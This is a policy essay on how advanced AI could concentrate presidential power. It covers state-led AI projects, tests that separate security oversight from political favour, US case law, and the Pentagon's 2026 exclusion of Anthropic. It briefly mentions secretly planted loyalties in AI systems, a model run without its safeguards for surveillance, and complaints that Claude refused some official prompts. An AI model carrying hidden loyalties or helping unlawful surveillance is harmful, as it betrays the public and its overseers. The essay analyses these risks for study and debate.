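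A thousand copies of one AI model have identical weights, so they will mostly respond in the same way to the same instruction. Whether they obey a ruler is therefore closer to one decision than to a thousand independent ones. Every copy will reject unlawful orders if the developer has trained the model to do so and the training holds, but none will if somebody has removed that training. This is why proposals for law-following AI attract so much interest, and why control over how a developer trains its models matters so much.

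### Can AI really replace the people a ruler needs?

One objection to the idea that rulers depend on willing helpers is that Stalin and Hitler found enormous numbers of them, and very few refused. If cooperation was that easy to get, AI would remove only a weak check on rulers' power.

Autocrats had to share money and power with generals and party officials to secure their cooperation, and they still risked a coup by one of them. This need for cooperation matters most as a check before a dictatorship exists, when an elected leader first tries to go beyond the law. At that point, his officials have careers and pensions that don't depend on him alone, and they have reason to fear prosecution later.

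It is also doubtful that AI will replace people smoothly enough for any of this to happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The criticism is fair, because people losing their jobs to AI can still vote as long as elections are real, and they might use their votes to stop the process halfway. Somebody also has to arrest people and guard prisons, and machines that can do this may arrive years after software that can write a legal brief.

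The argument can hold despite much of this, because a ruler doesn't need to automate the whole state. He could keep human police for ordinary duties, which most of them would consider lawful, and use AI for the work people are most likely to refuse, such as searching millions of private messages for signs of disloyalty. In the example above, using AI for that work reduces the number of people from 1,000 to 50. This would require AI systems that do analytical work reliably, but not robots or a collapse in employment, so it rests on a much weaker assumption than the one Kulveit and colleagues make about the whole economy.

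### Could a president use the developers this way?

Published model weights, which anyone can download, are the obvious objection to the claim that a few developers hold the AI. If free models trail the best ones by only a few months, opposition parties, newspapers and state governments will have tools nearly as good as the president's. However, running millions of copies takes a lot of computing power, and a few American companies own most of it. A lead of a few months could also matter much more if AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors.

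*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that existing law already looks adequate for the US government to take control of AGI as a military technology. It adds that informal monitoring and steering would be easier still and could grow as AGI seemed closer. The legal means described earlier mostly support this, though they support bargaining and exclusion more strongly than outright seizure.

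However, a government that gives a company orders may still not get what it wants. The company can sue, as Anthropic did over its exclusion by the Pentagon. Engineers can resign, talk to reporters or do the job badly, and a president has few people around him who could tell good work from bad. But this resistance is an unreliable safeguard, because misuse might require very little from a company. A small team running one capable model without its safeguards could be enough for a surveillance campaign.

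That leaves the courts, the legislature and the government's own staff. The Supreme Court overturned Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and he obeyed the ruling. Congress controls the budget. The fifty states have their own police forces and run the elections. A would-be autocrat would have a lot to overcome, so people who think the American system is robust have good evidence.

Truman's seizure was public, however, and people can't sue over surveillance they don't know about. Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override the president's veto, and courts rely on the executive to carry out their rulings. Kulveit and colleagues warn of a slower danger, that politicians may come to depend on AI systems for advice about what to enact and even what the law is. A judge or senator in that position can be no more independent than the AI's supplier. The claim that existing checks would fail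 is probably the argument's weakest premise if a president acts openly, but one of its strongest if he acts in secret.

### The case for putting the state in charge

Some people who take advanced AI very seriously want more state direction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He believes superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything, would give its first owner a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and that private companies guard their models so poorly that China could steal them. If he is right, leaving the work to start-ups would be reckless. He expected the US government to take charge of it within a few years. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan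 Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first.

Aschenbrenner also addresses the worry about domestic power. He argues that a government project would operate under the Constitution, with a chain of command and more than two centuries of practice in restraining those at the top, whereas a company has a chief executive and a board. If somebody must control superintelligence, he would rather rely on the institutions that already control the nuclear arsenal.

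Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), also want the state heavily involved, but they oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because they think rivals would notice it and sabotage it. They propose that governments deter each other from racing by threatening such sabotage, and that the United States keep track of advanced chips and protect model weights from theft. This would demand a lot of the government, but wouldn't require it to run a laboratory or choose among companies. Whether the deterrence would work is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to several views, including that of David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in 2025 about changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

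The theft of model weights is a serious concern. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign government steals its weights, so it has too little reason to spend money on preventing theft, and no company can match the resources of a foreign intelligence service. But a government can set security standards for every developer, or protect the weights itself, without gaining any say in what the models do or who may use them.

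### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. Losing control of the system would be catastrophic for its owner, since by assumption no army could defeat it. A system that could overpower foreign armies could also overpower the country that built it.

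Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over every other American, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. Racing makes this worse because the project has to be fast and secret, which leaves no time for public debate about who should control the result. The paper agrees with Aschenbrenner that a world led by a democratic America is preferable to one led by China, but doubts that America would still be democratic after winning the race.

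The argument relies heavily on the assumption of a decisive advantage. The paper doesn't argue that this assumption is true, and it points out that other states could keep up if military gains came gradually. The danger at home would probably remain even if gradual gains removed the case for racing. China can respond to a modest American lead by building its own AI systems, but the Supreme Court can't do the same to check a president. An advantage too small to matter between great powers might therefore still give a president a large advantage over the institutions that are supposed to restrain him.

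Advocates of racing also say that restraint is naive because China would race anyway. Katzke and Futerman answer with game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes that the other will. Their illustrative payoffs for one state are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
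|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, so a state would need to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. This result depends on the 2, the value of winning alone. If that were 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about this number. Katzke and Futerman set it low because the winner would risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy, so the domestic concentration of power is part of their case for international cooperation.

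They admit that trust can fail. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A government concerned only with survival would then go ahead. They propose inspections that would let each side verify whether the other was keeping to an agreement. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both papers model a state as a single actor with one set of interests. A president who expected to control the winning system might personally rate victory well above 2, even if his country should not.

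### Elected officials and company heads

Another rival position is that government control would be more legitimate, since somebody will decide how to build and use advanced AI, and at least voters chose the president. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center (2024) argues that the decision to pursue AGI now rests with a few people at very few companies, and that this is plainly undemocratic. The essay also argues that experiments in corporate governance don't solve the problem, because a board of directors can't adequately represent the societies its decisions affect.

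*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses two essays by the heads of AI companies, one of them *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and finds that both make their firms' authority seem natural. Neither essay mentions competitors, investors or revenue. Amodei, who holds no elected office, hopes that democracies will use AI to achieve an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position when the Soviet Union fell.

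But an election gives a president only the powers of his office for a fixed term, not every power he can obtain by bargaining with companies. His legitimacy also depends on voters being able to remove him, and the argument about concentrated power is that AI could weaken that ability. A public law, passed after open debate, would answer the Ash Center's complaint better than an official's private understanding with a chief executive. If Congress enacted rules on who may train the most capable models, that would be democratic control in a way that a phone call from the White House is not, even though voters elected the president.

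The strongest opposing argument is that private concentration of power is the greater danger. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that AGI could concentrate economic power among those who control it and so undermine democratic institutions. Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, explores a worse outcome, which he considers unlikely, where AGI concentrates the whole world economy and destroys those institutions. On this view, the companies already have the technology, the staff who understand it and the money to lobby, and if government gave up its leverage over them, no other body would be strong enough to resist them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also take this danger seriously, because a company's own leaders are best placed to plant a secret loyalty in its AI systems.

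At present there is more reason to worry about the state than about AI developers. The state has the army, the prisons and the power to tax, and a company that tried to rule by force would need all of these. A chief executive who breaks the law can go to prison, provided that the state is independent enough to prosecute him. That could change if developers came to control systems that a government could neither understand nor do without. In either case, people are protected when the state and the developers are independent of each other, because a state can't restrain a developer it depends on, and a developer that needs a president's goodwill can't refuse him. Support for regulating AI companies is therefore consistent with alarm at a president who makes deals with them, and many people worry about both.

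Kulveit and colleagues describe a problem with relying on the state to correct private concentration of power. If AI takes most jobs and the government supports people by taxing AI companies, citizens come to depend on the government instead of the companies, while the government no longer depends on taxing citizens.

### One state-led project or several firms

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares a single merged project with several separate ones. Hadshar and Davidson call it a rough research note. Their best guess is that merging the Western efforts would probably be bad overall because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. They also say that readers shouldn't be confident that merging would be good.

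| | One state-led project | Several firms |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | Less, though teams inside the project could still compete | More, though regulation could limit it and firms might also compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Pooled computing power could extend the US lead, but bureaucracy could shrink it and China might centralise too | A smaller combined effort, and less provocation |
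| Theft of weights | Fewer systems to defend and more government help, but a more tempting target | More systems to defend, though the government could supply or require good security |
| Access to advanced AI | Little commercial pressure to sell the best systems | Competition pushes firms to sell better systems to more people |
| Independent centres of power | One, closely tied to the government | Several, if the government doesn't direct them all |

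Competition gives outsiders access to AI and gives each firm the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing by the others. A single project could provide some of these benefits if, for example, the government confined it to safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, and required it to share its models with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Hadshar and Davidson prefer real competitors because a project that had become very powerful could ignore such rules or have them changed.

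Their conclusion depends partly on how they weigh the risk of an AI disaster against the risk of concentrated political power. They put the chance of disaster from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10%, and note that many people put it higher. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept the political danger of a single slow, bureaucratic project, because each extra project is another opportunity to build something uncontrollable. They also concede that regulation may fail to restrain competing firms, and that a single project may be the only way to keep model weights safe. Either would weaken their case considerably.

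They do not accept that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, the market can support at least two. Governments can also get involved through contracts and partnerships without merging developers.

Some proposals would avoid a national monopoly by making the project international. Two notes that Forethought published in January 2026 consider what would happen if the first project to build AGI became, in effect, a world government. *AGI and World Government* treats this as one of several possibilities, and one that would require AI progress to accelerate sharply. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of countries and includes a draft treaty. More governments would have a say, so no president could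 direct the project alone. But no competing project would exist to expose abuses, the same objection that Hadshar and Davidson raise against a merger of Western firms.

In 2026 the United States has several AI developers, and the president can bargain with each of them. Hadshar and Davidson expected that if there were more projects, they would keep some distance from the government, partly because a president's attention is limited. The Intel and Nvidia deals suggest that a president can give individual companies a lot of attention when he wants to. Informal control over several firms might be harder to supervise than an official project, which would presumably have a statute, a budget and congressional hearings.

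Having several developers also makes it easier for a president to find one willing to help with an unlawful use of AI, since only one needs to agree. If each of five developers had a 90% chance of refusing an improper request, independently of the others, the chance that all five would refuse would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The president would therefore find a willing developer about 41% of the time, compared with 10% if there were only one developer. But having several developers makes any advantage harder to keep, because the other four can go on selling comparable systems to Congress, the states, the press and everyone else. They can do that only while the president has no power to stop them releasing their models.

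## How security oversight differs from political favour

A president who can stop any developer from releasing a model can use that power against his critics, but a government without it could not stop a dangerous release. People who want the government to have this power therefore need a way to tell proper uses from improper ones.

Security oversight restricts or permits conduct because of the danger it poses, by criteria that would apply to any firm. Political favour is treatment, lenient or harsh, that depends on a firm's loyalty, speech, payments or connections, and it includes punishing critics. The two differ in the reason for a decision. Suppose an agency tells a developer to hold back a model for three months on the grounds that it is unusually good at finding flaws in banking software. The developer's chief executive has also just given $10 million to the opposition party. The order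 would read the same whether the model's abilities or the donation prompted it.

If officials state one reason and act on another, the stated reason is a pretext. Security makes a good pretext because outsiders can rarely check claims about it. The evidence may come from intelligence sources that an agency can't reveal, or it may amount to instructions for an attack, which nobody should publish. Judges have no intelligence service and tend to accept what officials tell them about threats. Congress has also removed much of their power to question such claims in cases about export licences and foreign takeovers. None of this implies bad faith, but the public can't tell an honest official with secret evidence from a dishonest one with none.

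### The objection that all oversight is political

Some people doubt that security oversight differs from political favour. Elected politicians decide which dangers to regulate, and presidents appoint the people who run the agencies. Deciding how much risk of a cyberattack to accept in exchange for a useful product is a value judgement. Scholars have made more general versions of this objection. Public choice theorists, who apply economic reasoning to politics, hold that officials mostly pursue their own interests. The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that nobody can take up a completely impersonal point of view.

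In *What Is Quality of Government?*, Rothstein and Teorell (2008) distinguish choosing a policy from applying it. They think the choice is partisan and ought to be. For example, there is no impartial way to decide between higher pensions and more support for families with children. But officials who apply a policy should "not take into consideration anything about the citizen/case that is not beforehand stipulated" in it. On this view, a party can campaign for strict rules on downloadable models, win the election and enact them without showing political favour, even though the rules hurt every developer of such models. It would be political favour if officials exempted a developer because it had backed the campaign.

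This standard prohibits more than corruption. An official who spares an ally out of loyalty may gain nothing personally, but he has still considered something he was legally required to ignore.

Rothstein and Teorell accept that impartial officials have personal attachments. A judge can be a devoted mother and an animal rights activist, as long as she keeps these commitments out of her judgments and stands aside from cases that involve them. People also follow different norms in different settings, so someone who bargains hard over the price of a house may still think it disgraceful to sell a verdict. They add that until the late nineteenth century many Swedish officials treated their posts as something like private property. Sweden's government now ranks among the least corrupt in the world, so countries can evidently acquire impartiality, and presumably lose it. *The Impact of Quality of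 Government as Impartiality* compares 52 countries using a poll of public administration scholars, and concludes that impartial institutions improve growth and people's trust in institutions. However, the poll measures experts' impressions, and 52 countries is a small sample for separating causes.

One limit of the reply is that impartial application can't make an unjust law just. Rothstein and Teorell say that apartheid laws would not be good government even if bureaucrats applied them with perfect impartiality. Similarly, officials could apply a statute against "any developer whose officers have criticised the armed forces" with complete consistency, and it would still be unjust.

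The reply's other limit, which matters more for AI, is that it assumes one person makes a policy and another applies it later. With five frontier developers and broadly worded statutes, one official often does both at once, because the first decision about a dangerous model also sets the policy on dangerous models. Politics and application stay separate only if officials commit to a criterion before they know which firm it will affect.

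### Six tests

Legal philosophers have worked on a similar problem under the name of the rule of law. The best-known list of requirements is by the American philosopher Lon Fuller. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) gives it, laws should be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and officials should act as the declared rules say. Jeremy Waldron argues that this list needs a matching list of procedures, such as a hearing and a chance to examine the evidence. Fuller's requirements and these procedures, along with Rothstein and Teorell's account of impartiality, suggest six tests for a decision about an AI developer:

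- a general rule that officials stated beforehand
- evidence open to some independent check
- the same treatment for like cases
- a remedy fitted to the danger
- a decider with no stake in the outcome
- a route of appeal.

A rule stated in advance lets a company know what will get it into trouble. Rothstein and Teorell describe women who sold food from run-down sheds beside an airport in St Lucia. The women didn't improve the sheds, because they could be evicted at any time and had no idea how much the health inspectors would want in bribes. A developer that can't predict what will bring a restriction has a similar reason to spend money on goodwill in Washington instead of on security.

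This test works poorly when a new danger arrives before anyone has written a rule for it, and frontier models are likely to produce such dangers. Governments can write rules for emergencies in advance, as many countries had done for public health before COVID-19, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the looser standards of an emergency may then spread into ordinary government. A rule can also be worded generally but affect only one company, as when a threshold that applies to "any developer" is set just above the size of the second-largest training run.

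The case for an independent check on the evidence is that officials should have to justify coercion to the people they coerce. *Rule of Law* proposes that officials explain, on reasonable demand, how they applied the rules, and let the person affected argue back. If the evidence is secret, a judge, a congressional committee or outside experts with security clearances could examine it instead. But these reviewers need rare technical skills, and they may owe their clearances to the executive they are supposed to check. Even an honest, expert reviewer normally sees only the file on the restricted company, and so could confirm that everything in it is true without learning that the agency never investigated a rival friendlier to the government.

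Comparing similar cases is probably the most informative test of whether an order reflects security concerns or political favour. If two developers have the same security flaw and only the one that has criticised the government gets an order, the flaw can't be the whole explanation. An agency's good record with most firms doesn't answer the critic's complaint, because, as *The Rule of Law and Equality* points out, a state can honour the rule of law for some people and not for others.

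However, with only five firms, there may be no comparable case. One publishes its weights, another sells to the armed forces and a third has a worse record on theft. An official who wants a different outcome for one firm can always find some difference to justify it, so it helps to know whether he named that difference before or after he decided. Agencies also have limited staff and must examine some firms before others. Rothstein and Teorell accept limits of time and budget as legitimate reasons, but a dishonest agency can use them as an excuse.

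A remedy fits a danger if it reduces that danger without doing much else. For a developer that guards its weights badly, the obvious remedy is better security, and cancelling its contract for payroll software would look like punishment. A remedy can also be too weak. A fine that leaves the weights exposed suggests that the agency wanted the money or didn't believe its own warning. This test is least useful when the possible harm is enormous and nobody knows how likely it is, because officials can then defend almost any remedy as proportionate.

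The requirement that the decider have no stake comes almost directly from Rothstein and Teorell, who say that an official handling public contracts can't have a financial interest in any bidder. It is hard to apply to a president, who always has a political interest in how companies talk about him and can't withdraw from his own office. At lower levels of government, many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Excluding them all would reduce an agency's conflicts of interest but leave it with much less expertise.

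According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the affected party in an appeal should get an impartial tribunal, a lawyer, a chance to question witnesses, and reasons that respond to the arguments. But appeals are slow, and a hearing that takes six months is of little use against a three-month delay. They are also much better at catching unfair punishment than unfair reward, because a company that receives an undeserved waiver won't complain about it, and its rivals often can't show the concrete injury that a court requires.

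These tests are evidence of officials' motives but can't establish them alone, because honest officials in a hurry will fail several tests and dishonest officials who are careful can pass most of them.

### Three invented cases

Congress could ban the release of models that can break into power grids but let any developer buy an exemption for $1 billion. The rule would be general and public, every buyer would pay the same price, and a court would enforce the bargain. The officials selling the exemptions would be impartial by Rothstein and Teorell's definition, because the law sets the price. But, as with the revenue shares on chip sales to China, the scheme would fail the test of remedy because the payment does nothing to reduce the danger, and the test of stake because the government profits from it. It therefore wouldn't be security oversight. Since treatment would depend on payment, it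 would count as political favour, even though officials' friends would get no advantage.

A pollution tax, which many economists prefer to a ban, works where society can tolerate some of the harm and wants less of it. A defender of the scheme could compare it to such a tax, but anyone who thinks that one attack on the grid would be intolerable has no reason to sell permission at any price. The fee may be a reasonable choice for those who think the danger is modest, but if they are right, the ban was probably too strict.

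In another case, an official sincerely believes that published model weights are dangerous because nobody can recall them. She restricts publication under a rule she announced a year earlier. Several of her closest friends run a company that sells access to a model with secret weights, and its sales rise.

The gain to the official's friends is only weak evidence of favour, since nearly every restriction helps the competitors of whoever it restricts. But her friends may be why she has heard the case for keeping weights secret so often, and this can lead even sincere officials into regulatory capture. Rothstein and Teorell would have her withdraw from the decision, although she has done nothing corrupt. Because the rule may well be right, it would be better to have someone without such friends decide again than to cancel it outright. If he reaches the same result, the restriction stays and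 the public has more reason to trust it.

The opposite problem arises when an official makes a sound decision for a bad reason. For example, an official might resent a chief executive for mocking the president on television and search for something to use against the company. He finds that its model weights are stored on a server that a competent thief could break into. An independent laboratory confirms the flaw, which violates a published rule.

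Cancelling a security order because an official issued it out of a grudge would leave the model weights exposed and put the public at risk. Upholding it would show officials that they can act on a grudge as long as they find a real fault, and most large companies have one. If an agency inspects only the president's critics, it will find violations only among them. The order is much easier to defend if the agency also inspected friendlier companies and gave the same order to those with the same flaw.

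### Mixed motives in court

American courts handle cases like this one with a rule from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle, an untenured teacher in Ohio, telephoned a radio station and told it about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. About a month later the superintendent recommended that the school board not rehire him, and the board followed the recommendation. The superintendent's letter cited the call and an obscene gesture towards students as examples of Doyle's lack of tact. Doyle had also sworn at students and argued with cafeteria workers over how much spaghetti they had served him.

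The lower courts ordered the board to take him back because the First Amendment protected the call and the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision. The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside and established a two-step test. The employee must first show that protected speech was a motivating factor. The government must then prove that it would more probably than not have made the same decision without the speech, and if it does, it wins. Lawyers call this but-for causation, meaning that the decision would have been different but for the speech. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* calls the government's answer the "same-decision defense".

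The Court reasoned that a rule based on motive alone could leave an employee better off for having spoken. A teacher who expected to lose his job could make himself hard to dismiss by calling a radio station. By the same logic, a developer that expects a security order shouldn't be able to block it by insulting the president first.

Under this test, the government's order against the developer with the exposed server would probably survive in court if friendlier companies had received the same order. If they had not, the government would struggle to show that it would have issued the order without a political motive. Its treatment of similar companies therefore matters in court as well as in political argument. Anthropic's lawsuits over its exclusion by the Pentagon in 2026 raised this question of motive.

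One weakness of the test is that the government holds most of the evidence about its own reasons and has many lawful grounds for acting against a large company. An official who plans ahead can build a file on those grounds before acting. Another weakness is that if the government proves its defence, the company recovers nothing, even if officials singled it out partly for its speech.

A company can sometimes challenge a government decision on the ground that the stated reason was a pretext, without proving that officials were punishing speech. Administrative law requires agencies to give genuine reasons for their decisions, and the U.S. Supreme Court enforced that duty in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence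 showed that his own department had gone to great lengths to get the Justice Department, or any other willing agency, to request the question. The Court accepted that its review was deferential but said it was "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free" (quoted in Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees With Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added*).

Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*, he predicted that opponents of future administrations would make full use of the new approach. His worry is reasonable, since almost every important decision has some political motive and litigants could demand officials' emails each time.

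But the ruling is narrow. The excerpt in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019) distinguishes the ordinary case, in which an agency has both stated and unstated reasons, from this one, in which the only stated reason seemed invented. The Court sent the matter back to the agency without forbidding the question. The ruling also gives little help against pretext in export licensing, which is exempt from this part of administrative law.

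### Pressure without an order

Informal pressure leaves no order to challenge, so courts first have to decide whether an official was persuading or coercing. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered objectionable for young people. The commission could not ban anything, but its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions to the attorney general, and a police officer visited afterwards to see what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped circulating the books. The commission said it had only given advice, but the Supreme Court held that it had censored the publishers by intimidating the distributor.

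In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo supervised insurers in New York. Some of them sold policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members, and her investigation found violations of state law, including coverage for intentional crimes. According to the NRA's complaint, she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. The Court had to assume the allegations were true because no trial had taken place.

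The NRA had a First Amendment claim on those facts. Such a claim requires conduct that a person could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of official harm meant to punish or suppress speech. Under the opinion, an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat, so "help me and I will overlook your violations" falls under the same rule as "help me or I will prosecute". A real violation also doesn't excuse an official who enforces the law in order to silence the violator.

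The alleged facts also do badly on the tests of whether like cases are treated alike and whether the remedy fits the violation. The complaint alleged that two bar associations and a psychologists' association in New York offered similar insurance, and that Vullo had agreed to ignore such policies if Lloyd's cooperated. Her settlements with the insurers barred them from selling any insurance that the NRA endorsed, even lawful policies.

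Many appeals courts distinguish coercion from persuasion by looking at an official's tone and regulatory authority, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the recipient felt threatened. No single factor is decisive, and Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a separate opinion that these are only guideposts. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that officials may still consult a company if they genuinely want to help it comply with the law. A security agency can therefore call a developer about a flaw and press the point hard, but the call becomes suspect if the official also brings up the chief executive's interviews.

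Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that coercion alone isn't unconstitutional, since the government can hardly enforce laws without it. She thought courts should separately consider whether officials retaliated, and could use the *Mt. Healthy* test to do so. Under that test, a regulator like Vullo might win by showing that she would have pursued the insurers anyway.

This protection for companies is limited. The Supreme Court left open whether Vullo was personally immune from paying damages, and the appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The doctrine also covers only speech, so it doesn't apply when an official pressures a developer to sell the government shares or to hire one of his allies, though doing so may break some other law.

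### Weighing a pattern of decisions

One decision rarely reveals an agency's motive, but several together may. Bayes' rule shows how much they should change an observer's mind. The observer starts with the odds that political favour, rather than security, drives the agency's decisions. For each new decision, the observer multiplies those odds by the probability of that decision if favour is the motive, divided by its probability if security is the motive.

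Suppose an agency repeatedly has to restrict one of two developers, one of which has criticised the president. The observer begins with a 20% chance that the agency is acting out of political favour, which is odds of 0.25. If it is, it restricts the critic with probability 0.9 each time. If it is acting on security grounds, the probability is 0.5, because the two companies' products are equally risky. Each restriction of the critic therefore multiplies the odds of favour by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After four such restrictions, the odds are 0.25 × 1.8⁴ = 2.62, which is a probability of 2.62/3.62, or 72%.

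Suppose the critic's products are riskier, so that an agency concerned only with security would restrict the critic with probability 0.8. Each decision then multiplies the odds of political favour by only 1.125, and after four decisions the chance of favour is 29%.

| Times the critic is restricted | Chance of favour, equal risk | Chance of favour, critic riskier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
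| 1 | 31% | 22% |
| 2 | 45% | 24% |
| 3 | 59% | 26% |
| 4 | 72% | 29% |

If the products were riskier, it would take about 20 such decisions instead of four to reach 72%. Two people can therefore agree on everything the agency did but disagree about its motive, because they disagree about how dangerous the critic's models are. Independent tests of those models could do more to settle the argument than another example of a restriction.

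Prior beliefs also matter. If the products are equally risky, a supporter of the president who starts at 5% should be at 36% after the four decisions, and an opponent who starts at 50% should be at 91%. They would still disagree, but both should be much more suspicious than before.

The calculation treats the four decisions as independent evidence, which they may not be. If an agency judged the critic once and three later orders followed from that judgement, the four together are worth little more than one, and the answer is closer to 31%. The observer also has to count the decisions that went the other way. If a fifth order restricts the president's ally, the odds fall by a factor of five (0.1/0.5), and the 72% becomes 34%. A dishonest agency can therefore easily reduce suspicion by restricting an ally once, mildly and in public.

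Even a well-founded 72% wouldn't decide a lawsuit. A judge could find that favour was a motive, since civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not, but the government could still show that it would have made the same decisions without that motive. The dates would also matter. If the company began to criticise the president only after the first order, its criticism can't have caused that order, and only the three later orders are evidence of retaliation.

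## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's products by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in California found that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them. An appeals court in Washington found that the officials had good security reasons for the exclusion and that the criticism had not caused it. Both courts considered largely the same events, so the case is useful for trying out the six tests.

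### From a contract to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that can kill without a human decision.

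In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil, and officials told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put a similar term in all its contracts for buying AI. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also made his case publicly in a long essay in January and a *New York Times* interview on 12 February.

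Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered his department to designate it. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred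 those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two different statutes. The next day Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. By 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days and had barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

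More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon contract.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Soldiers need tools that follow instructions. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and an officer who needs an answer within minutes has no time to work around a refusal. In 2025 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a similar fault during a battle could lead to deaths. Michael also testified that Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of the company's exclusions.

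Officials became more worried after an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use, but an official could still reasonably wonder what the company would do if it objected to another.

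Another argument is that, in a democracy, elected officials rather than company heads should make such decisions. Congress and the courts already limit surveillance and the use of force, and if every supplier added its own limits, commanders would have to track a different list for each product. Thayer (2026) makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

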